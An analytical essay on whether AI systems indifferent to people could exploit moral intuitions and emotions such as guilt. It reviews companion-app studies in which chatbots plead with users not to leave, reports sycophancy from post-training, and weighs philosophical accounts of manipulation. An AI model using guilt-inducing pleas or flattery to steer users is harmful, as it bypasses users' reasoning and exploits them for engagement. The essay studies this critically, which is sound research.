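# Manipulation of human moral intuitions by AI systems that do not care about people

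## Moral intuitions, moral emotions and concern for others

People's sense of right and wrong gives others a way to influence them. Guilty people tend to make amends, and outraged people want to see someone punished. A conversational AI system could, in principle, use such feelings to steer people while giving no weight to their welfare.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment on companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then sent a goodbye, such as "I'm going to head off now". One group got the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", which the researchers had taken from commercial apps. Some people laughed it off ("I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"). Among those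 who wrote back and whose chats the researchers reviewed by hand, about 54% answered politely and about 21% pushed back.

The plea implies that leaving does harm, a belief that ordinarily produces guilt. But participants' ratings of how guilty they had felt did not explain why they stayed longer. The researchers had suspected this, since guilt usually requires a relationship and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A plea that appeals to guilt can therefore keep someone talking for some other reason.

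So the question of whether an indifferent system could move people through their moral feelings breaks up into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. A system can predict what will move a person morally.
2. It can choose its words for that effect alone, whether or not they give the person a good reason.
3. People respond, in what they judge or in what they do.
4. Defences, such as telling people what the system is doing, setting rules for it and overseeing it, can stop the influence or at least weaken it.

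The danger is greatest if AI systems can predict people's moral reactions, choose appeals that exploit them, and succeed in manipulating people, while the defences against this fail. Jessie's plea is evidence only about how people respond, because the researchers chose the words.

### Language models, agents and post-training

Jessie ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which, then writes by producing likely continuations one piece at a time. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to give the replies they want, often by rewarding replies that human raters or other models score highly. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that works through many steps towards a goal with little human input. A plain chatbot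 answers whoever writes to it, but an agent may also choose whom to contact, and when, as part of a longer task.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes language models as driven by statistical likelihoods in language, and concludes that their advice does not come from any commitment to truth or other values. This description fits models after the first stage of training better than it fits finished ones. Post-training gives a model strong leanings, which depend on what its developers rewarded. One known result, noted by De Freitas and colleagues, is that chatbots that learn from consumers' preferences may flatter users and echo their beliefs.

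### Moral intuition

A moral intuition is a quick judgement, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt illustrates it with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and emotional harm even though the story rules it out. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is.

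The central claim of Haidt's social intuitionist model is that intuition usually produces a moral judgement and reasoning comes afterwards, to defend it. Haidt defines moral reasoning as a conscious, effortful process in which a person works through information about people, in steps, to reach a verdict. An intuition appears in the mind with a feeling of good or bad attached, without the person being aware of any steps.

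Haidt's model has six links. Suppose a woman tells a friend how a man named Robert mistreated her. The friend immediately feels that Robert behaved badly (intuitive judgement) and then searches for arguments that support the feeling (post hoc reasoning). She may use those arguments to persuade someone else (reasoned persuasion). Hearing someone she likes condemn Robert also influences her, even without an argument (social persuasion). Haidt thinks the remaining two links are rarer. She may reason her way to a verdict against her own intuition (reasoned judgement), or imagine Robert's side and so trigger a competing intuition (private reflection).

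Reasoned persuasion matters most for a machine that talks. Haidt hypothesizes that when an argument changes someone's moral view, it does so mainly by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not through its logic. If so, a persuader doesn't need a good argument, only words that trigger the right intuition, and listeners will supply the reasons themselves. Social persuasion is also relevant because people tend to agree with those they like, and companies design companion apps to be likeable.

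In one study that supports the model, Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they still usually called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch the acts predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, because much of its support comes from research outside morality. He means it to describe how people judge, not how they should.

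### The objection that reasoning also changes minds

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that Haidt underestimates the role of reasoning, and they question his evidence. Being unable to state a reason doesn't show that there wasn't one. People may have sensed that Julie and Mark were taking a risk, even though it turned out well, and later studies found that judgements about such taboos do take risk into account. People can also easily say why assault or cheating is wrong, so incest may be a poor guide to the rest of morality. In a well-known group of experiments, a foul smell or a bitter drink seemed to make moral verdicts harsher, but the effect almost disappeared once a meta-analysis added the unpublished studies.

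The failure of the smell experiments is evidence against the idea that any bad feeling can be used to manipulate moral judgements. Kumar and May think emotions change moral judgements when they connect with what a person believes about the case. "I need you" makes that connection because it gives the listener a reason, true or false, to think that leaving is unkind.

There is also evidence that arguments have a small effect on what people do. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which students who studied a case for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. In the first study of *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, 2,161 people read either a neutral text or one of five arguments for donating. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more out of a possible $10 bonus.

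It is harder to say whether the logic of the argument persuaded people to give. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference between the effects of a philosophical argument and an image of a single child in need. When the charitable-giving researchers compared 90 arguments across 8,982 readers, the more effective ones mentioned children, named specific results of a donation or stressed large benefits at low cost. Answering counterarguments predicted donations less well. Haidt could fairly reply that mentioning children triggers an intuition even when the mention is part of an argument.

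One experiment suggested that people respond more to the strength of a moral argument when they have time to think, but the result did not replicate. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending sex between consenting adult siblings. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had time to think about it. Herec and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 347 Czech students and then with 717. The strong argument was very slightly more persuasive in the larger run and no more persuasive in the smaller one, and time to reflect made no difference in either.

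Much of the change in people's moral judgments may not come from reasons. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas several times. Those who changed their answers between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to change again by the third. People who said they had thought more about a case, or had discussed it, accounted for only a small share of the changes.

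*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester-long introductory moral philosophy course and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. Both groups rated controversies such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty at the start and end of the semester. The philosophy students' views changed more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the drop in reliance on intuition was associated with changed views, while more deliberation was associated with more confidence. The two groups looked similar at the start, but the students chose their own courses and described their own thinking, so it's unclear what caused what.

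If Oktar and colleagues are correct, Haidt and his critics are each partly right. Argument does change minds, mainly by making people distrust their first reaction. Reflection would then limit how far anyone could manipulate people through their intuitions, provided that people stop to reflect. They may not do so when the advice comes from an AI. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, a language model's moral recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and only patently absurd reasons seemed to weaken it.

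### Moral emotions

A moral emotion is a feeling tied to right and wrong or to other people's welfare. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, identifies them by two features that vary by degree. These emotions arise easily even when a person has no stake in what happened, and they incline people to help others or uphold the social order. Compassion scores high on these features, while fear scores low because it mostly responds to threats to oneself.

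| Emotion | What sets it off | What it makes people want to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Believing that one has hurt someone, above all someone close | Apologise, confess, make amends |
| Anger, including outrage on behalf of others | Seeing an injustice, a betrayal or an insult that nothing justified | Punish or humiliate the offender, put the injustice right |
| Compassion | Seeing suffering or sorrow in another person | Help or comfort that person |
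| Gratitude | Seeing that someone has deliberately done one a good turn | Give thanks and repay the favour |
| Shame (in Western societies) | Believing that one's whole self is defective | Hide or withdraw |

Moral emotions are useful to a persuader because each one prompts a particular kind of action, so the choice of emotion matters. Someone who wants a donation would do better to stir compassion than shame, because people who feel ashamed tend to withdraw.

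In ordinary life, moral emotions track people's welfare fairly well, because people who look as if they are suffering usually are, and friends who say they feel hurt usually do. But these emotions respond to appearances, so appearances alone can trigger them. Haidt describes an experiment in which he and John Sabini showed people Hollywood film clips of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. The viewers presumably knew that the victims were fictional, but they still disliked endings in which the victim forgave the wrongdoer and grew from the experience. They were most satisfied when the wrongdoer suffered and knew why, preferably in public.

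Guilt works the same way, since people need only believe they have caused harm to feel it. Haidt notes that people who feel neglected in a relationship commonly make their partner feel guilty, and that this is often effective. Between partners, the tactic usually conveys some real information, because the neglected person is in fact unhappy, but Jessie's plea conveyed none. The researchers had assigned it to one group in advance, so the same words would have appeared regardless of who was leaving or what had been said.

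### Concern for welfare and behaviour that looks caring

Concern for welfare means giving weight to how a person fares for that person's sake, and not only as a means to another goal. It is easy to confuse with a kind manner because the two often lead to the same acts. A useful contrast is Haidt's *Homo economicus*, an imaginary creature who cares only about her own well-being and cooperates with others when she expects to gain by it. She might be a pleasant colleague for years, but the difference would show when kindness did not benefit her. She would feel no guilt over a harm that only she knew about, and other people's misfortunes would not move her.

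A version of this test that leaves out feelings also applies to machines. A system that selects among possible replies would be concerned for a person's welfare if a reply's effect on that person counted in the selection even when it did nothing for the system's other goals. An indifferent system gives that effect no weight in itself, while a malicious one treats harm to the person as a gain. An indifferent system may treat people well for as long as doing so serves its goal. A system's warm phrases are weak evidence of concern, because post-training can reward them directly.

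When users say goodbye to an AI app, they want to leave, but a company that earns money from time spent in the app would like them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. Replika, which advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares", replied with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation 31% of the time. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose), never did. This would be expected if its makers cared about users, but Flourish was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, so its makers had less to gain by keeping users in the app.

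## When influence by an indifferent system counts as manipulation

Calling a plea like "I need you!" emotional manipulation seems right, but it is hard to say why. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about how to make that definition precise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypassing" means that the influence never enters a person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, then nagging and guilt trips don't count. If it covers every influence other than a reason, then too much counts, including graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview. Counting every appeal to emotion as manipulation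 doesn't work either, because making someone feel guilty about a plan that really is seriously wrong may not be manipulation.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate, while coercion leaves people with only one rational option, the one the coercer wants. They treat deception, which plants false beliefs, as one way of manipulating. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, does the same. It uses "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, because people can in theory resist either. In practice the two often mix, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits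 and also shames clients about their bodies.

### Four test cases

The rival definitions agree about many examples, but they come apart on cases like these:

- Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he repeats things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!", until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. He makes no secret of what he wants. The philosopher Anne Barnhill devised this example.
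- Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving stops her by exaggerating how badly her other friends would think of her.
- A sales system has learned that a certain customer buys when it gives her true and relevant facts, so it gives her nothing else. It would switch to flattery or lies if they sold more.
- An engineer builds a recommender to show people videos and adverts that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The recommender learns to pair propaganda urging insurrection with adverts for guns, because even users who find the videos repulsive keep watching.

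### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision.

The best argument for this account starts from how people feel when they discover they have been manipulated. They resent a coercer for limiting their options, but they feel played by a manipulator because they realise they didn't understand their own motives at the time. Everyone is under countless influences, and people can allow for the ones they know about. The account also explains why digital platforms cause so much worry. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers were feeling "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook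 said it had never used this to target adverts.

Mike is a problem for the account because he hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt are usually trying and failing to hide their strategy, which would make them would-be manipulators. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Mike's works in the open. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives a hypothetical digital example in *(Online) Manipulation*. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and does her best to ignore it, yet she begins to have doubts about not having children.

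Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Whether Mike manipulates Janice would then depend on how alert she is, and some of the blame might shift to her for failing to notice. This objection is weaker than the examples, since Susser and colleagues treat the attempt to hide as central, which depends only on the manipulator. But it does show that, in practice, disclosing an influence would be enough to end the manipulation on their account.

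### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, a belief should be true and relevant to the situation, a desire should fit what the person believes there is reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to whatever matters most. The account suits moral emotions well because it distinguishes fitting guilt from excessive or misplaced guilt. If a chatbot isn't hurt when a user leaves, the user's guilt about leaving it is misplaced.

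People disagree about which emotions are fitting, so Noggle had to decide whose ideals count. He chose the influencer's, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the liar believes to be true. On this view, Irving manipulates Tonya because he gives her a belief he knows to be false. But Mike does not manipulate Janice, because in Barnhill's story he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents.

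Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that judging manipulation by the influencer's own ideals leads to strange conclusions. He imagines Egon, who values only his own desires and sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them, so by this standard he never manipulates anyone. If, in a weak moment, he treats someone honestly and kindly, he leads that person away from this ideal, so his kindness counts as manipulation.

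Werner's deeper objection is that the account is underdetermined, because it doesn't settle what a person who wants to avoid manipulating others should do. They have to apply their own ideals and also judge what is ideal for someone else. Suppose Mike asks what he would want in Janice's place. If he imagines being there with his own values, he may learn little about what is good for her, but if he imagines having her values, he is no longer applying his own ideals. Noggle could settle the matter only by taking a position on what is really good for Janice, which he designed the account to avoid.

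Noggle had already made two changes that bear on this objection. In 2018 he suggested keeping the influencer's ideals for judging whether a person acted wrongly, and using objective standards for public policy. Werner thinks this would split the concept in two and leave the problem about personal conduct unsolved. Noggle's later "mistake account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Acting against one's better judgement counts as a mistake, so the account covers Janice if she gives in while still believing she should go. But it remains unclear who decides what counts as a mistake.

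The 1996 account has another gap when applied to machines. Barnhill describes Maria, an extreme narcissist who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. An indifferent AI system may be more like Maria than like Egon. If it has no ideals for people's beliefs and feelings, it can't try to make them fall short of those ideals, so nothing it did would count as manipulation under this account.

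### Exploiting a weakness

Another approach defines manipulation by how the influence works. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined it as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues offer a version for AI, under which an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer. It must do so by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making. None of these conditions concerns what the system or its makers intended, so the definition can apply to the recommender.

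It is hard to say what counts as a weakness. Being quick to feel guilt or compassion is often a good trait, and a charity that truthfully describes a hungry child relies on it. Calling this trait a weakness implies that every such appeal exploits one, but denying that it is a weakness leaves it unclear why Mike's guilt trip is manipulative, since he need not have lied. One could say that an appeal exploits a feeling when the person making it doesn't care whether the situation calls for that feeling. But this shifts the focus from the target's weakness to the influencer's reasons for choosing the appeal, where Klenk thinks it belongs.

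### Indifference to reasons

On the indifference view in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), an influencer manipulates a person when it aims at some effect but does not choose its means in order to reveal reasons to that person. Revealing a reason means helping people to act, think or feel as they have reason to, because they recognise that reason. Both arguments and displays of emotion can do this.

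Klenk's test in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is whether the influencer would still have used the same method if it had not revealed reasons. A persuader would have chosen a different method, but a manipulator would have kept it as long as it worked. Klenk earlier called manipulation "careless" influence, but he dropped the word because it suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. They may care a lot about their goal and about which method will achieve it, and are indifferent only to whether the method shows the other person a reason.

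Klenk counts both Mike and Irving as manipulators. Mike's fear is a real consideration for Janice, and if he had mentioned it so that she could weigh it, he would have been persuading her. But he manipulates her only if he would have used the guilt whether or not it gave her a reason to stay.

The view's most distinctive implication is that even the truthful sales system manipulates its customer. Klenk discusses a politician, based on an example by Moti Gorin, who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because they win votes. Klenk thinks that she manipulates the voters, and the same reasoning applies to the sales system. It is hard to accept that the conversation itself is manipulative, since the customer gets true and relevant facts and can weigh them for herself. The view is more convincing as a warning about the system, because she can rely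 on its honesty only as long as being honest helps it make sales.

Klenk's definition may also be too broad. He accepts that it makes much ordinary selling manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. That answer is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a much milder criticism. He also suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This looks dated now that language models can produce and check long arguments, although a system can be able to give reasons without choosing its words for that purpose. In 2024 Klenk wrote that a key challenge for the view is to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

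Werner's objection doesn't apply directly to Klenk, because the indifference view doesn't depend on anyone's picture of another person's ideal state. Werner thinks the indifference view is more transparent, since it gives people a rule about how to treat each other. But Klenk still has to specify what revealing a reason involves. A choice may be good for a person's finances and bad for their family, and it is unclear which reasons an influencer must try to reveal.

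### Manipulation without intentions

The recommender has no human manipulator in the usual sense, since its engineer expected it to show people things they already liked. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues' summary of their paper *Manipulative Machines*, argues that the algorithm itself can still manipulate people. The argument starts from the idea that manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it to.

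If manipulation doesn't require intention, accidental influence seems to count as manipulation too. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, is at dinner with friends when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink heavily. He suddenly longs to get drunk. The sight of the stranger bypassed his rational decision-making, but the stranger did not manipulate him.

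Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way partly explains why it occurs. The recommender shows propaganda partly because propaganda makes people watch more than they would rationally choose to, whereas the effect on Daniel plays no part in explaining the stranger's appearance. Klenk similarly looks at functions instead of intentions. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, whatever any particular designer intended. His chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* approaches manipulation from the target's side. It defends the view that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour, and that such an injustice need not involve anyone's intentions.

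Even people may be able to manipulate others without intending to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but her gifts still look like an attempt to do so. Someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious could deny that Joan manipulates anyone.

The condition that Pepp and colleagues propose works well for a system that learns from people's reactions. Suppose a chatbot writes "please don't leave me" because earlier users stayed when they read it. The phrase's effect then explains why the chatbot uses it. If the chatbot picked up the phrase from novels, its effect on users may play no part in the explanation, and the case is closer to Daniel's stranger. So identical words can be manipulative in one system and not in another, and a transcript alone may not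 show which. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one that would have been chosen to reveal reasons. This comparison is easier to make with software than with a politician, because researchers can run the same system with a different goal and compare its messages.

The table applies the four main accounts to the test cases. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definition for AI outputs, but the table extends it to Mike and Irving.

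| Account | Mike's open guilt trip | Irving's exaggeration | Sales system that states true facts | Recommender that nobody meant to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No; a failed attempt at most | Yes | No, if its influence is open | No; nobody intended it |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | No; he thinks the guilt is fitting | Yes | No | No; nobody attempted it |
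| Exploiting a weakness (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes, if the guilt degrades her decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if he would use guilt regardless of her reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some philosophers doubt that a better definition would resolve these disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no single feature common to every case. Cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, for instance by exploiting vulnerabilities or by being hard to see through. Barnhill suggests, more practically, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This is sensible advice for studying chatbots, because it is useful to know that a plea was false or exploited guilt, whichever definition is correct.

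### Indifference to reasons and indifference to welfare

Irving's case is the only one on which all four accounts agree, and he acts for Tonya's own good, so concern for someone's welfare doesn't rule out manipulation. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed may love the child and have good reasons for wanting it to sleep. On Klenk's view, they still manipulate the child because they choose whatever works rather than what would help the child see those reasons.

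An agent can also be indifferent to people's welfare without manipulating them. Klenk gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine. Even if the marketer doesn't care how readers' lives go, whether the poster manipulates them depends on whether the marketer chose its contents to show them the reasons for taking the medicine. Similarly, an AI system whose task was to explain a medical choice clearly might give the patient's welfare no weight in itself and still choose every sentence to show the patient relevant reasons.

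To show that a system manipulates people, one has to look at how it chooses its means of influence. Evidence that it doesn't care about them is not enough, because a system can be indifferent to people without manipulating them, and it can manipulate people it cares about. Indifference to people's reasons and indifference to their welfare may still go together in practice. A system rewarded only for sales or viewing time gives weight to neither unless it affects the result. Concern for welfare could give such a system a reason to hold back when an effective appeal would hurt someone, but it would not guarantee that the appeal was honest.

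### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how someone is influenced, from outcome harm, which results from what the person then believes or does. On many accounts, manipulation involves process harm because it interferes with people's ability to make up their own minds. An AI system that manipulated someone into believing they had no friends could cause both, if the person went on to self-harm.

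Rational persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who accepts good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal, without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child suffers even though nothing was wrong with how the person was persuaded. Irving's exaggeration is the opposite case, since it may keep Tonya safe. Even so, it seems he should have used an honest method if one would have worked, which suggests there is something wrong with the manipulation itself.

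Some philosophers do not accept that manipulation is harmful in itself. Sarah Buss points out that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that courtship often involves much of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen, even if the final choice is theirs. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, so the wrong in a particular case might be a broken promise or an invasion of privacy.

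This disagreement affects what researchers should measure. If process harm is real, a companion app can wrong a user who stays for only a few more messages and comes to no further harm, and a study that measured only lasting damage would miss that wrong. Klenk's broad definition complicates this because it counts some influence that leaves a person's reasoning intact as manipulation. The customer who hears only true and relevant facts suffers no process harm as El-Sayed and colleagues understand it, but she could still suffer outcome harm if she spent money she later needed for rent.

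## Predicting moral feelings without sharing them

Influencing someone through guilt requires predicting what will make them feel guilty. People often do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Research on empathy suggests that a system without feelings need not be bad at this, because empathy includes at least two abilities. Cognitive empathy is accurately representing what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is responding to another person's feeling with a corresponding feeling of one's own.

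*Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024) describes a third kind, motivational empathy, which some researchers prefer to call compassion. It means wishing another person well, and includes being willing to spend time or other resources to help. This kind comes closest to concern for welfare. A con artist might understand a widow's loneliness, and even feel sad about it, without wishing her well.

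### Evidence from psychopathy

The best-known evidence that people can understand feelings without sharing them comes from studies of psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of guilt and empathy and, often, by crime or violence. *Responding to the emotions of others* (Blair, 2005) reviewed four studies of whether people with psychopathy could work out what others believed, wanted or intended. Three found no impairment, and the fourth used a rating scale that is not a typical measure of this ability. But people with psychopathy had weaker bodily reactions, such as changes in skin conductance, to other people's sadness.

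Blair describes roughly the reverse pattern in autism. Autistic people had difficulty representing other people's mental states, but there was only weak evidence that they responded less to other people's emotions. If either ability can fail while the other works, the two probably rely on partly separate brain systems.

The separation was incomplete even in Blair's review. In all but one of the studies that tested it, people with psychopathy were worse than others at recognising fearful faces. Blair attributes this to a problem with the amygdala, a brain region that helps produce emotional responses to fearful and sad expressions. Some of what people know about each other's feelings may therefore come from their own emotional reactions.

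The deficit looks even broader in two later meta-analyses. Campos, Pasion and colleagues, in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Psychopathy was associated with lower affective empathy, by about 0.40 standard deviations, and lower cognitive empathy, by about 0.22. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, pooled data on 15,016 people and found a weak negative correlation (−0.22) between psychopathy and taking other people's perspectives.

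Part of this may come from how researchers measure cognitive empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) gave 227 people a questionnaire and a test. In the test, participants looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, chose which of four words described each person's feeling, and rated how much they empathised. Those with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at understanding others, but they were no worse at choosing the right word. Their affective empathy was lower on both measures. Utanğaç and Lander also cite a meta-analysis in which questionnaires about cognitive empathy explained only 1% of the variation in scores on behavioural tests.

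Those participants came from the general population, where severe psychopathy is rare. However, *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* reports a similar result for prisoners, whose psychopathy scores were largely unrelated to how well they read emotions from people's eyes.

It is also uncertain whether psychopathic people lack the ability to share others' feelings. Utanğaç and Lander cite a review by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent evidence of empathy deficits in psychopathy. They also describe brain imaging in which psychopathic offenders showed less activity than other people in empathy-related regions when they observed emotions, but similar activity when researchers told them to empathise. Perhaps some of these offenders can share feelings but usually don't.

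The evidence from psychopathy is therefore more mixed than Blair's review alone suggests, but it still supports the modest claim that people can judge someone's feelings accurately while barely sharing them.

*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* describes a common theory that psychopathic people understand feelings normally but don't share them, which would explain how they charm and manipulate people. The tests above ask people to name feelings or explain what someone is thinking. They don't measure charm or show that psychopathic people are skilled manipulators, because it is harder to know what to say to a sad person to get money out of them than to recognise that the person is sad.

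*The Dark Empath*, by Heym, Kibowski and colleagues, is also easy to misread. They surveyed 991 people, mainly students and paid online participants, about their empathy and three "dark" traits, which were narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to exploit others). They then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. One group of 128 people had strong dark traits and little empathy, while the 175 "dark empaths" had strong dark traits but also a lot of empathy.

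Dark empaths scored high on both affective and cognitive empathy, so they are not examples of people who understand feelings without sharing them. The study does suggest that people can share others' feelings and still treat them badly. In a subsample of 301, participants reported how often they had made others feel guilty over the past year, on a scale from 6 to 30. Dark empaths averaged 10.3, compared with between 8 and 8.5 for the two groups without strong dark traits. The group with dark traits and little empathy averaged 17.5, but it had only 17 members in this subsample. The scores measure how often people said they used guilt, not how often it worked.

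### How language models score

For *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), Williams and Rosman gave 11 language models standard psychological tests between June and November 2024. The table shows the results for the three strongest models, with human scores that Williams and Rosman took from earlier studies.

| Test | Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
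| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | Choose the emotion that fits a situation | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (118 psychology students in Sydney) |
| Strange Stories | Explain misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and persuasion | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (the best group, British eight-year-olds) |
| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes | Name the emotion in a picture | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (200 master's students in Milan) |
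| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | Report how far one shares other people's feelings | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | About 44 (200 psychology undergraduates) |

The first test is the most relevant because it requires people or models to work out an emotion from a situation, and the human comparison group set a high standard. GPT-4o did better than the psychology students, and the other two models did about as well as the students. Smaller models did much worse, with Falcon-7B scoring only 0.15. The Strange Stories result is less impressive than it looks because all the human participants were children. On pictures of eyes, GPT-4o's lead over the Milan students was not statistically significant, and Gemini recognised happiness only 6% of the time. The students were better than all three models at recognising fear.

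The models may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. But developers have since released much more capable models, so the results probably understate what models can do now.

To manipulate people's moral feelings, a system would need to predict more than these tests cover. The picture test includes anger and disgust but not guilt or compassion. Knowing how most people would feel in a situation is also different from knowing how one user will react to a particular message.

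In another way, the tests require more than manipulation does. An indifferent system only has to predict what people will do, and it could learn to do that from earlier conversations without correctly understanding what anyone felt. For example, someone who expected guilt to keep people talking to the chatbot Jessie would have correctly predicted that they stayed, even though guilt does not seem to have been the reason.

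### What a questionnaire about feelings measures in a model

Williams and Rosman interpret the models' low scores on the Toronto questionnaire as confirmation that the models understand feelings without sharing them, and say that language models lack genuine emotional experiences. They may be right, but a questionnaire can't establish whether a model has such experiences.

When people fill in such a questionnaire, they draw on memories of how they have reacted to others, and even then their answers are an imperfect guide. Williams and Rosman told the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. A model's answers then depend heavily on what its developers trained it to say about itself. If one developer trained a model to deny having feelings and another trained the same model to claim them, the two versions would get very different scores.

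Five of the 11 models scored exactly zero. A model could score zero by giving callous answers or by declining to describe any feelings, and these would mean different things. If a companion app's character scored 60 by saying it was deeply moved by other people's suffering, few researchers would take that as proof that it had feelings, and they should be just as cautious in interpreting a low score.

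Williams and Rosman see practical advantages in a system that understands feelings without having any, because it can support people consistently without becoming emotionally exhausted. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that an AI companion doesn't run out of patience or feel discomfort at a user's distress. The same steadiness could help a manipulator. Blair argues that seeing someone's sadness normally discourages people from doing whatever caused it, and a system without affective empathy would lack that inhibition.

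### Representations of emotion inside a model

Fabes and colleagues explain how a model could detect distress without feeling anything. A writer's word choice, hedging, punctuation and sentence length are all clues to their emotions. In the text that models learn from, these clues often appear alongside explicit descriptions of how people feel, so a model can learn the association and apply it to a new user.

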